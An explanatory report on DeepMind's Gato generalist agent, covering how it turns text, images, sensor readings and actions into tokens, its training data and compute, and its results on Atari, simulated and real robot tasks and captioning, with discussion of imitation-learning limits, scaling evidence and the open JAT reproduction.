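# DeepMind's Gato and the single-policy path to general AI

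## What was Gato meant to show?

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced in May 2022. It is a generalist agent, meaning that a single network with one set of weights (the numbers adjusted during training) performs many different tasks. Gato played Atari games, stacked blocks with a robot arm, captioned photographs and held simple conversations. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks by having it imitate recorded behaviour (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022).

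Separate programs could already do each of these things, often better. DeepMind wanted to know whether one network could do all of them, and whether that was a route to more general AI. This report uses "the single-policy path" to mean the proposal to train a single network from scratch on recorded behaviour from many tasks at once, then enlarge it.

### Policies, rewards and tokens

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the policy takes in the screen's pixels and outputs "left", "right" or "stay". In most current systems the rule is a neural network, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights.

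Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over time. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explained this with Breakout, as played by someone who sees the pixels and the score and controls the paddle but has never seen a ball bounce. Because the goal was to maximize the total score and not just win the next point, DeepMind's agent learned the fairly far-sighted strategy of digging a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could destroy bricks from behind.

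Gato learned by behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy an expert's actions without using rewards. To clone a Breakout expert, for example, someone records each screen and the button the expert pressed, then trains a network to predict the button from the screen. This is usually much easier than learning by trial and error, but plain cloning copies the expert's mistakes as well as its good moves. For the game and simulation tasks, Gato's experts were mostly programs trained by reinforcement learning.

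The remaining terms, "token" and "transformer", come from language modelling. A token is one integer in the sequence a model reads or predicts. It can stand for a piece of a word, an image patch, a sensor reading or a button press. A transformer is a network that processes such sequences by calculating, at each position, how much every other position matters. To continue "Paris is the capital of", for example, it has to give a lot of weight to "Paris" and "capital".

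Pretraining is the first stage of training, and it is broad and expensive. For instance, a network may learn to predict the next token in text from a large part of the web. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on a smaller set of examples for one job, such as a few thousand English sentences paired with French translations.

### One architecture or one set of weights

Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that until 2013 most people in the field thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games. DeepMind changed that with the deep Q-network (DQN). In February 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that DQN had learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29.

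Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the 49 games. They used the same arrangement of layers and the same learning algorithm for every game, along with the same settings, which they had chosen by an informal search on five games. Each network started from random weights and got about 38 days' worth of play in its own game, so the Breakout network learned nothing about Boxing.

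The computation required therefore grew with every game. *Double DQN*, a refinement of the method from the same year, used a network of roughly 1.5 million parameters (roughly, weights). Training took about a week per game on one graphics processor, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). At that rate, training on 49 games would take one processor most of a year.

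Reed and colleagues explicitly distinguish using one architecture for all tasks from using one set of weights for all tasks. Before Gato, sharing only the architecture was much more common, in Atari, in the control of simulated bodies and in board games. Under that approach, 600 tasks require 600 networks, and somebody has to pick the right one for each task. A network that uses one set of weights has to infer from its input which task it faces, and what it learns in one task may help or harm it in another, an effect known as transfer.

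There were exceptions within single families of tasks. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), one set of weights learned 57 Atari games and exceeded median human performance on them. The main obstacle was balancing the games. The learning algorithm responds to the size of the rewards, so a game that awards thousands of points at a time can dominate training over one that awards single points. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it doesn't use rewards, but the tasks still compete for capacity in the same network.

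The drawback of separate weights was most obvious in robotics. Reed and colleagues write that a laboratory had to collect new data and retrain whenever it changed its hardware. They therefore argued for an agent that could adapt from a few examples to a new embodiment, meaning a new body with its own sensors and actions.

### The forerunners

Researchers had trained a single network on different kinds of tasks before Gato appeared in 2022. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained their MultiModel on eight tasks at once: speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, sentence parsing and four directions of translation. It performed well below the best specialist models. On English-to-French translation, it scored 30.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the state of the art was 40.5.

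The more informative comparison was with the same architecture trained on a single task. With joint training, image classification accuracy fell from about 67% to 66%, while the share of fully correct parse trees rose from 11.7% to 14.5%. Parsing had little data of its own, and adding only the image data raised its score to 12.7%, a small but surprising gain because photographs contain no information about grammar. Kaiser and colleagues conjectured that such tasks share some underlying computations. None of the eight tasks involved acting in an environment, though.

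*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) centred on acting. In its plan, a copy of the big network learns a new skill by slow trial and error. The original then trains on the copy's stored inputs and outputs, along with records of every older skill worth keeping, so it learns the new skill without forgetting the rest. Gato's training divides the work in much the same way. Specialist agents learn by trial and error, and imitation then merges their skills into one network. Schmidhuber also expected that fitting many skills into one network would force it to reuse parts across related skills, and so learn the next one faster. Reed and colleagues class Schmidhuber's report as a position paper, which seems fair, since it set out a design that nobody had yet built at scale with a transformer.

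Two papers from June 2021 supplied the missing format by treating control as sequence prediction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, wrote each recorded episode as a repeating pattern of three items: the return still to come, the state, and the action. The return still to come at step t is just the sum of the later rewards,

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + … (to the end of the episode).

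The transformer learns to predict each recorded action from everything before it. The user then specifies a high return at the start, and the model produces actions to match, with each reward subtracted from the target as it arrives. In a toy example, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph. When they asked it for the best possible return, it produced shortest paths. The method can therefore do better than the average of its data, which plain behaviour cloning does not reliably do. Trained on recordings of three simulated walking and hopping bodies, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 46.4 for behaviour cloning and 63.9 for the strongest conventional competing method. Results on Atari games were more mixed. On Qbert, it scored 15.4, while the same competing method scored 104.2.

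Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, divide the record more finely. Their Trajectory Transformer treats each number as a token, so a state of N numbers, an action of M numbers and a reward take up N + M + 1 tokens per time step. The model predicts future states and rewards as well as actions, so it can plan by generating several possible continuations and keeping those with the highest predicted reward. Janner and colleagues note that if the model predicts only the next action, it performs the simplest form of behaviour cloning, one token at a time.

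Gato kept the format of the 2021 papers but dropped the planning and the requested returns. Those papers had trained separate weights for each task, whereas DeepMind trained one model on hundreds of tasks, plus text and images.

### What scale had done for language

The confidence behind this came largely from language models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had trained OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, to predict the next token of text, then tested it without fine-tuning. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more English sentence, GPT-3 would continue with its French translation. This is in-context learning, which means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the input without changing the model's weights.

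Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters upward. The average score over 42 benchmarks rose with each increase in size, and rose fastest when the input contained several examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with instructions alone and 71.2% with examples. The second score matched or beat those of models fine-tuned for the task that also had no documents to consult. GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, noted that GPT-2, a model less than a hundredth of the size, mostly lacked the ability to do tasks without specific training.

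There was also a formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power law in model size, data and computation. For model size N that means

loss ∝ N^(−α), with α a small positive constant,

so each tenfold enlargement cuts the loss by the same fraction, provided data and computation don't become the bottleneck. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's width or depth made little difference. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. For anyone planning an agent, this suggested spending less effort on clever design and more on size.

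### The hypothesis and the case for it

Reed and colleagues hypothesized that one agent could be trained to be generally capable on a large number of tasks, and that it could then adapt, with little extra data, to succeed at even more. They did not expect any agent to excel at every imaginable control task, least of all at tasks far from its training data. They proposed building such an agent by scaling up data, computation and parameters while continually widening the range of tasks. They thought language would help connect the tasks, since the same instruction can make sense for agents with very different bodies.

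"A Generalist Agent" gives some practical reasons for using a single sequence model. Researchers don't have to design a separate network for each domain, with assumptions about that domain built in. They can also train on more data, because the model can use anything that can be turned into a sequence of tokens. The paper adds an analogy with the brain, whose regions for vision, hearing and movement have similar structures. Blind people can even learn to "see" through a camera that stimulates the tongue. The analogy is suggestive, but it is little evidence of whether a transformer trained by imitation would behave the same way.

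The historical reason is the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had won out over methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed. Under that assumption it makes sense to build in expert knowledge, and doing so helps for a while. But computation keeps getting cheaper, the hand-built approach levels off, and a simpler method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models began to beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s. Computer vision followed the same pattern.

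Sutton's bitter lesson only partly supports Gato's programme. The methods in his examples are general, but the winning systems are often narrow. The program that beat Kasparov, for instance, only played chess. Training a separate DQN for every game is as faithful to the bitter lesson as training one Gato for all of them. One set of weights would be better than many if there were positive transfer between tasks, and in 2022 the evidence for that came mostly from language.

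The scaling laws call for similar caution because Kaplan and colleagues measured them on text, which is abundant on the web. Reed and colleagues concede that no dataset of comparable size existed for control. They thought the gap could close, partly because a good specialist agent can generate as much high-quality data as needed in a simulator. That works for games and simulated robots, but someone first has to build the simulator and train the specialist.

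Reed and colleagues also kept Gato small, at about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, so that it could control a real robot in real time. They could show directly only that the approach worked at this modest size, and their broader claims were extrapolation.

The paper, by 20 DeepMind researchers, appeared on 12 May 2022. Scott Reed conceived the project, wrote the first prototype and led the work, and Nando de Freitas oversaw it from the start. DeepMind's announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), only described what the network did. In the paper's conclusion, however, Reed and colleagues predicted from the scaling trends that performance on all the tasks would rise with more parameters, data and computation, and wrote that by scaling up and refining the same basic approach "we can build a useful general-purpose agent".

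## How can one network play Atari, move a robot arm and write text?

Gato's designers turned every kind of data into one long sequence of tokens and trained a single transformer to predict parts of it. According to Reed and colleagues, the network uses context to determine whether its next output is text, a button press or a joint torque (the turning force at a robot's joint). Code outside the network does the task-specific work, translating screens, sensor readings and actions into tokens and back.

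### Turning everything into tokens

Text was the easy part because language models already had a standard method for it. A standard program splits the text into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed list of 32,000, numbered 0 to 31,999. A common word may take one token and a rare word several.

Button presses and other discrete choices are already whole numbers, from 0 to 1,023, and they keep their values. The integer 5 can therefore stand for a joystick direction in one sequence and a fragment of text in another, so the network has to distinguish the two using the surrounding tokens.

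Gato splits each image into square patches of 16 × 16 pixels and arranges them in reading order. An image of 80 × 64 pixels gives 5 × 4 = 20 patches. Each patch takes up one place in the sequence but, unlike other tokens, it is not an integer. A small image-processing network turns its pixels directly into a vector, the list of numbers that the transformer works on. For every other token, the model looks up a vector in a learned table. It then adds more learned vectors that mark a patch's position in its image and an item's position within its timestep, which is one round of observing and acting.

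Sensor readings are harder, since they are continuous and differ enormously in scale. Gato first squeezes them with mu-law encoding, a formula familiar from audio compression:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(μ|x| + 1) / log(μM + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256.

Here x is the reading and sgn(x) is its sign. The logarithm spreads out small values and compresses large ones, and the formula maps readings between −256 and 256 to values between −1 and 1. The software clips anything outside that range, divides the range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number. The resulting tokens run from 32,000 to 33,023, just above those for text.

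Suppose a sensor measures a torque of 5 newton-metres at a robot's joint. The formula gives log(501) / log(25,601) ≈ 0.6125. Counting bins from 0, that falls in bin 825, so the token is 32,825. To go back, take the middle of the bin, about 0.6123, and invert the formula:

x = ((μM + 1)^0.6123 − 1) / μ ≈ 4.99 newton-metres.

Every torque between about 4.94 and 5.04 newton-metres gets the same token. Near zero, the bins are only about 0.0002 newton-metres wide, so small readings keep much more detail.

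Gato doesn't apply the formula to actions, because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of its environments. A torque command of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665, which decodes to about 0.2998.

This rounding may hurt performance. *A System for Morphology-Task Generalization via Unified Representation and Behavior Distillation* (2022) applied the same formula and the same 1,024 bins to simulated bodies of many shapes. Its network did better when it predicted continuous values directly, and the paper tentatively attributes the difference to approximation errors.

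Using one token per number also makes sequences long. Simple bins were still in use three years later, when *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) described a robot whose actions consist of 5 × 14 = 70 numbers, each rounded to one of 256 values. More recent methods try to pack a short run of actions into fewer tokens. *OAT* (2026) sets out three requirements for such a scheme: it should compress heavily, every sequence of tokens should decode to a valid action, and the tokens should have a natural left-to-right order. Gato's bins meet the second requirement but don't compress across numbers or timesteps. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the bins with a pair of networks that encode and decode each run of actions, trained to minimize the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction.

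### What the network predicts

The transformer has 1.18 billion parameters in 24 layers. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. For a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the loss is

Loss = −Σₗ mₗ · log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁),

added up over all the sequences in a training batch. The factor mₗ is a mask. It equals 1 if token l is text or an action and 0 if it is anything else.

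Training scores the network only on the text and action tokens in the record, and the penalty is larger the less probable the network made the correct token. If a Breakout expert pressed "left" and the network had given "left" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6.

Gato therefore takes images and sensor readings as input but never learns to predict the next ones. Oriol Vinyals, a co-author of the Gato paper, described the lack of image output on the Lex Fridman Podcast as a design choice for the time being. It keeps a small network from using its capacity to generate images. But it also means Gato can't predict the results of its actions, so it can't plan as the Trajectory Transformer does.

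Vinyals also suggested representing actions as words. Gato has to learn from scratch what the number for "up" means in Atari. If the action were the word "up" instead, the network could use what it had learned about that word from text.

### Where the recorded behaviour came from

Control tasks made up 85.3% of the data used to train Gato. Plain text made up 6.7%, and the remaining 8% paired images with text, such as captioned photographs and questions about pictures.

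For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a specialist agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of the episodes it played during training. For DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D worlds, the team trained a single agent on 18 levels, then recorded it playing 255 levels and held one of those back for testing. Modular RL consists of simulated walkers, hoppers and humanoids with various limbs removed. DeepMind trained a separate agent to control each body and repeated the training from 30 random starting points per body.

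The expert for BabyAI, a grid world in which the player follows written instructions, was a built-in bot rather than a trained network. The bot finds optimal solutions using information the player doesn't have, which matters for imitation, as discussed below.

Many of these recordings come from agents that were still learning, so they contain plenty of bad play. Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes whose total reward was at least 80% of the expert's, measured as the expert's best average over a long run of episodes. For the real robot arm, they kept only the attempts that ended in a successful stack. Rewards therefore determined which episodes Gato learned to imitate, even though its loss doesn't include them.

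### Telling the network which task it faces

An Atari screen shows which game is being played, but in some other tasks the input doesn't identify the task. The same simulated walker may have to stand, walk or run, and its sensor readings at the start are the same in each case. If a network is trained on all three, those readings don't identify which one the user wants.

DeepMind used demonstrations, rather than task numbers, to indicate which task Gato should perform. A quarter of the training sequences began with a prompt taken from another episode by the same specialist on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which showed the finished task, and the other half came from random points. When testing Gato on control tasks, the team by default prompted it with a successful demonstration. These prompts identified a task Gato had already learned, but did not reliably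 teach it new ones.

A deeper reason for wanting a prompt is self-delusion, a fault in which a model takes its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analysed this fault seven months before Gato, and Reed and de Freitas were among its co-authors.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. When the model has to choose for itself, it can't see the contents, so it picks a box at random. But in its training data, box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it. If the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain of winning, though its true chance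 is one half.

Write θ for the hidden fact (where the prize is), a for the action and o for what the agent observes afterwards. The deluded model updates its beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The correct update leaves out P(a | θ), because the model chose to open the box without access to θ, so the choice itself is not evidence about θ. The model can still learn from what happened after it opened the box.

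The error can build up over time. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, where the best paid out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. The expert chose the best machine on 60% of its turns. They ran each version of the imitator three times, for 20 rounds each. The version that counted its own choices as evidence got stuck on a bad machine in two of its three runs, and in one of those it won only 5 times in 20. The version with the corrected update ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three. These few runs only illustrate the mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on them.

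Gato is open to this fault because it reads its own past actions in the same format as an expert's. BabyAI looks like a larger version of the prize-and-frog problem, because its bot knows things the imitator can't see. If the bot heads straight for a hidden object, the imitator may learn that heading straight for a spot means the object is there.

A demonstration helps because an expert chose its actions, so they are valid evidence about the task. Once the task is clear, the network is less likely to draw false conclusions about it from its own actions. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations have the same effect. This problem should therefore be small in a game with a distinctive screen.

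But prompts don't remove the problem. *Shaking the foundations* proposes letting the learner act during training and having the expert show, at each point, what it would have done in the learner's place. A fixed set of recordings can't provide those demonstrations, and Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

Imitators can also learn to rely on false cues, even when the task is clear. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic example from self-driving. If the recordings include the dashboard, where the brake light tends to be on already when drivers are braking, the network may learn to brake in response to the light instead of the hazard on the road. A demonstration prompt would do little to correct this mistake.

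### One turn of the control loop

With a robot arm that stacks blocks, the standard procedure goes as follows.

1. The software tokenizes a successful demonstration and puts it at the start of the sequence.
2. The cameras and sensors supply an observation. The software tokenizes it and appends it, followed by a separator token.
3. The network gives probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one at random according to them. This is the first number of the action. The software appends it, the network predicts the second number, and so on up to the fifth.
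4. The software decodes the five tokens into three movement speeds, a rotation speed and a gripper command, and sends them to the arm.
5. The arm moves, a new observation arrives, and the cycle starts again at step 2. Once the sequence is longer than 1,024 tokens, the oldest ones drop out.

In Atari, one token is a complete action. In conversation, the software turns the tokens back into text, and the user's reply serves as the next observation.

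### How much fits in the window

A window of 1,024 tokens holds several hundred words of English, but very little robot experience. The stacking tasks come from *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a benchmark in which an arm has to put a red object on a blue one while a green one lies in the way. The agent sees two camera images of 128 × 128 pixels, and each image makes 8 × 8 = 64 patches. One timestep then needs roughly the following:

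| Item | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Two camera images | 128 |
| Joint angles | 7 |
| Position and orientation of the gripper | 7 |
| Gripper opening | 1 |
| Separator | 1 |
| Action | 5 |
| **Total** | **149** |

Each timestep of the robot arm takes 149 tokens, so six complete timesteps fit in 1,024 tokens. At 20 steps per second, they cover 0.3 seconds of a 20-second attempt. The benchmark also provides each reading for the last three timesteps, and including those would reduce the number that fit to five. A game with an 80 × 64 screen and one button press per step needs only 22 tokens per step, so 46 steps fit.

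Image tokens make up 86% of each timestep of robot data. Only the five action tokens, about 3% of the total, count towards the loss, so the network processes a lot of robot data for each number it learns to predict.

A full 20-second demonstration would take nearly 60,000 tokens, 58 times the size of Gato's context window. The prompt therefore holds only a fragment of the demonstration, and that fragment has left the window after Gato takes seven steps of its own. When running Gato, DeepMind added a memory of the network's earlier internal states, which let it use information from somewhat further back, but DeepMind had not trained the network with that memory.

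### The training budget

Training ran for 1 million steps. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which makes

1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 524 billion tokens.

A common rule estimates the computation as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weights. For Gato this gives

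6 × 1.18 billion × 524 billion ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ operations.

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI computing, counting operations in this way is better than working from the hardware, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how close the chips came to their top speed. The hardware method is still a useful check. Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI, took the hardware to be 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for four days. At their top speed of about 123 trillion operations per second each, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²² operations in that time. The two figures agree if the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, which is quite normal.

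Plain text makes up 6.7% of the total, or about 35 billion tokens, which is small even by the standards of 2022 language models. It probably had a disproportionately large influence on the weights, because every text token counts towards the loss, while most tokens in an image-based control task don't.

### Why Gato stayed small

A simulator can pause while the network computes its next action, but a real arm keeps moving. At 20 steps per second, Gato had 50 milliseconds to process two images and produce five numbers. It ran on a single Nvidia GeForce RTX 3090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs.

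The standard loop was too slow to control the robot, because the network predicts the five numbers of an action one at a time, which takes five passes. For the robot, DeepMind blanked out the action tokens in the training input, so that the network learned to predict all five numbers in one pass. The drawback is that it chooses each number without using the others.

The team also cut the context to a single timestep, rather than the six calculated above. On the physical arm, Gato therefore saw neither a demonstration nor its own recent actions. This was tolerable because the arm only had to stack blocks, so the task was always clear. But motion is hard to judge from a single snapshot, and the arm responds to commands with a delay. For that reason, *Beyond Pick-and-Place* had supplied sensor readings from several recent steps.

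Even after these changes, the 1.18-billion-parameter model exceeded its 50-millisecond time limit by about 10 milliseconds. A network ten times larger would have been far too slow on the same card, and one the size of GPT-3 would not have fitted into the card's memory. Reed and colleagues expected better hardware to allow larger models over time.

Running the network on a remote computer allows a larger model, but then the robot depends on the connection. *ACT-JEPA* (2025) lists this dependence among the drawbacks of large token-by-token models, since drones and self-driving cars can't carry the hardware needed to run them. It favours predicting a whole sequence of actions at once. The robot can then carry out several steps for each pass through the network, but it reacts more slowly if something changes in the meantime.

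## How well did Gato do the tasks it was trained on?

Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on about three quarters of its control tasks. It did well in 3D worlds and at following instructions, but it scored far below the experts on many Atari games and wrote poor text. For each simulated task, DeepMind ran Gato 50 times and averaged the scores, using one set of weights and no fine-tuning.

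### How the scoring works

A Breakout score and a walking robot's reward are in different units, so Reed and colleagues put every task on a common scale. A random policy gets 0% and the specialist agent that supplied the training data gets 100%:

expert score = 100% × (Gato − random) / (expert − random).

Suppose random button presses earn 2 points in Breakout and the expert earns 702. If Gato averages 352, its expert score is (352 − 2)/(702 − 2) = 50%.

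Gato passed 50% of the expert score on more than 450 tasks. This percentage measures how well Gato scored relative to the expert, not how often it won, so it could pass 50% on a game and still lose to the expert every time. Reed and colleagues count the 450 out of 604 tasks, but 8 of those are text and image datasets, which have no expert to compare with. Counting only the 596 control tasks in their table raises the share only slightly, from about 74.5% to 75.5%.

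Gato's overall results depend heavily on DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D worlds whose levels make up 254 of the 596 control tasks, or 43%. Gato came close to the expert on more than 200 of these levels. But the expert was a single agent that had trained on only 18 levels, so on nearly all the others, a score of 100% means matching an agent that had never trained there, which may be a fairly low standard.

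### Atari

Gato's training data included recordings of 51 standard Atari games. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of them, including Pong and Crazy Climber but not Breakout, and got more than twice the human score in 11. The single-game agents that produced the recordings outperformed Gato.

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on only the 51 Atari games. It beat the average human in 44 of them. In the other seven, the experts it imitated were also below the human average, so it reached human level in every game where its recordings contained play that good. The architecture and imitation method were evidently good enough for 44 games, but Gato, which also had to learn all the other tasks, fell below the human average in 21 of those.

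There are at least three possible reasons. Gato may have been too small to learn 51 games alongside hundreds of other tasks. The tasks may also have interfered with one another, since an adjustment that helps with a robot arm could make the network slightly worse at Pong. Or Gato may have had too little practice at Atari, because most of its training sequences came from other tasks.

If the problem is capacity, a larger network should fix it, and Reed and colleagues lean towards this explanation. If it is too little practice, longer training might be enough at the same size. Interference would be a bigger problem for the single-policy path, since it might get worse as tasks are added. To separate practice from the other two, one could train two networks on the same number of Atari tokens, one with the other tasks added and one without. The comparison of 23 games with 44 can't do this, because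 it changes both the amount of Atari data and the number of competing tasks.

### Instructions, tools and simulated bodies

On BabyAI, the grid world with written instructions, Gato scored over 80% on all but three levels. It scored 59% and 74% on two levels that involve unlocking doors, and 75% on BossLevel, the hardest. Two earlier systems had trained on BossLevel alone, with a million demonstrations. The older one scored 77% and the newer one 90%, so Gato came close to the older system while also learning hundreds of other tasks. Some of Gato's shortfall against the BabyAI bot it learned from may be unavoidable, because the bot had information that Gato lacked.

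Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Gato trained on 45 of them and scored over 50% on 44, over 80% on 35 and over 90% on just 3. It seems to have learned nearly all the tasks but done most of them a little worse than its teachers.

Gato's results were more divided on the DM Control Suite, where the agent controls simple simulated bodies. When it received the bodies' positions and speeds rather than images, it scored above 80% on 18 of 30 tasks, between 50% and 80% on three, and below 50% on the other nine.

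Reed and colleagues also trained a second specialist, their smallest network at 79 million parameters, on all 50 Meta-World tasks, using recordings from 50 single-task experts. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average, and as far as they knew it was the first agent to come near 100% on all 50 tasks at once. The network was one-fifteenth of Gato's size, which suggests that Meta-World doesn't need much capacity on its own. Its result is hard to compare with Gato's, however, because the two networks learned from different recordings and were scored differently. A success rate counts whether the arm finished the job, whereas an expert score also falls if the arm is slow.

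### Stacking blocks with a real arm

Gato's most direct comparison with a published specialist was on a physical robot. The task, from *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, was to stack blocks that came in five groups of three, some with shapes much harder to stack than others. In the first test, none of the five groups had appeared in training, and Gato made 200 attempts at each. In the second, the training data included the same shapes. The baseline was a network that had learned only this task, also by imitating filtered recordings.

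| Success rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes: Gato | 24.5% | 33% | 50.5% | 76.5% | 66.5% | **50.2%** |
| New shapes: baseline | 23% | 39.3% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 66% | **49%** |
| Familiar shapes: Gato | 58% | 57.6% | 78.5% | 89% | 95.1% | **75.6%** |
| Familiar shapes: baseline | 75.6% | 60.8% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 78.3% | **74.6%** |

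The result on new shapes is a tie, because the gap of 1.2 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of Gato's average, which is about 1.5 points over 1,000 attempts. The averages for familiar shapes are just as close, but Gato was almost 18 points worse on the first group and almost 17 points better on the fifth. The familiar-shape results also come from an earlier version of Gato's architecture, so a different network played Atari in the main results.

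Gato's robot arm drops half its blocks, so it isn't ready for a factory. Still, the robot result is probably Gato's best evidence that one network can take on hundreds of tasks without doing worse at a particular one. Gato's performance suffered heavily on Atari, but any loss on the robot arm was too small to detect. The robot result also comes from a single task with plenty of data. Training for the new-shape test used about 15,000 successful attempts on the real arm and 387,000 in simulation.

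### Captions and conversation

For text, Reed and colleagues show samples rather than benchmark scores, and call Gato's abilities rudimentary. The captions are the fairer sample because they are Gato's first three for each of the first several test images. Some are fine, such as "A man in a blue suit with a white bow tie and black shoes" for a photograph of a man in a suit. For another photograph, one caption describes a big truck in the middle of a road, while a second begins "Man biting a kite".

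The conversations were hand-picked, so typical ones were presumably worse. Gato's replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong. AI Business' *DeepMind's Gato* (2022) highlighted the example that many readers remembered, in which Gato named Marseille as the capital of France in one exchange and Paris in another.

DeepMind had set up these conversations with the same opening text it used for Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model. Gato was less than 1/200 that size, and little of its training data was plain text. Reed and colleagues thought further scaling would probably improve the answers. That was a reasonable guess for text, given GPT-3's results, but those results were weak evidence about whether scale would also improve control.

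### Three sizes of Gato

DeepMind trained three networks on the same data, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, to test how scale affects control. Reed and colleagues averaged each network's expert scores within every domain, then averaged the domains, so a domain with one task counted as much as DeepMind Lab with its 254 levels. Larger networks did better by a significant margin at the same number of training tokens.

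Enlarging Gato from 79 million to 1.18 billion parameters made it better at tasks it had trained on, and the gains had not clearly stopped at the largest size. This was encouraging for anyone deciding whether to build a somewhat larger version.

It's much weaker evidence about where the trend leads. A natural formula for a score that improves with size and then levels off is

score(N) = S − k · N^(−c),

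where N is the number of parameters, S is the ceiling, and k and c determine how quickly the score approaches it. The formula has three unknowns. Three measurements are generally just enough to fix them, which leaves no measurement to check whether the formula is right. The range was also narrow, a factor of 15 from smallest to largest, which is far less than the ranges behind Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws for language.

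The vertical axis is a further problem. A language model's loss can keep falling for a long time, but an imitator's expert score has little room above 100%. A curve that climbs towards 100% may show only that larger networks copy more faithfully. It can't show that a still larger one would play better than its teachers, or learn a task that no teacher had recorded. (DeepMind tested held-out tasks separately.)

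The horizontal axis also slightly favors the large network. The 1.18-billion-parameter network needs about 15 times as much computation per token as the smallest one, so the smallest could have trained on about 15 times as many tokens with the same computation. The time limit applied only to the physical arm, so DeepMind could in principle have tested a fourth, larger network on the simulated tasks alone.

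### Why imitators tend to stop at their teachers' level

In behaviour cloning, a network with zero error would act exactly like its teacher and get the teacher's average score. If the teacher never found the tunnel strategy in Breakout, no recording contains it, and nothing in training would lead the network to look for it.

In practice, the network makes errors, and they add up over a long task. A stacking attempt lasts 400 steps. If one action in 1,000 were a mistake the arm couldn't recover from, the chance of getting through all 400 steps would be 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Real mistakes are often recoverable, but even a small one can put the arm in a position the expert never reached, where the network has no example to follow.

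Gato's training data left out the experts' worst episodes, so an imitator can do better than the experts' average across all their episodes. But filtering can only select from what the experts achieved. Reed and colleagues suggested offline reinforcement learning as one way past this limit. It also learns from recordings, but it uses the rewards in them to work out which actions led to better results, and it can combine good parts of different episodes.

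### JAT, an open reproduction

Outsiders could not easily check DeepMind's results without the data and weights. In 2024, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face and several French research institutions released a similar agent called JAT, along with its code, its training data and the experts that had produced the control recordings. Their paper, *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, describes a network less than a sixth of Gato's size, trained on eight Nvidia V100 processors for about nine days, or 72 processor-days. Gato took 1,024 processor-days, going by Lennart Heim's assumptions about the hardware.

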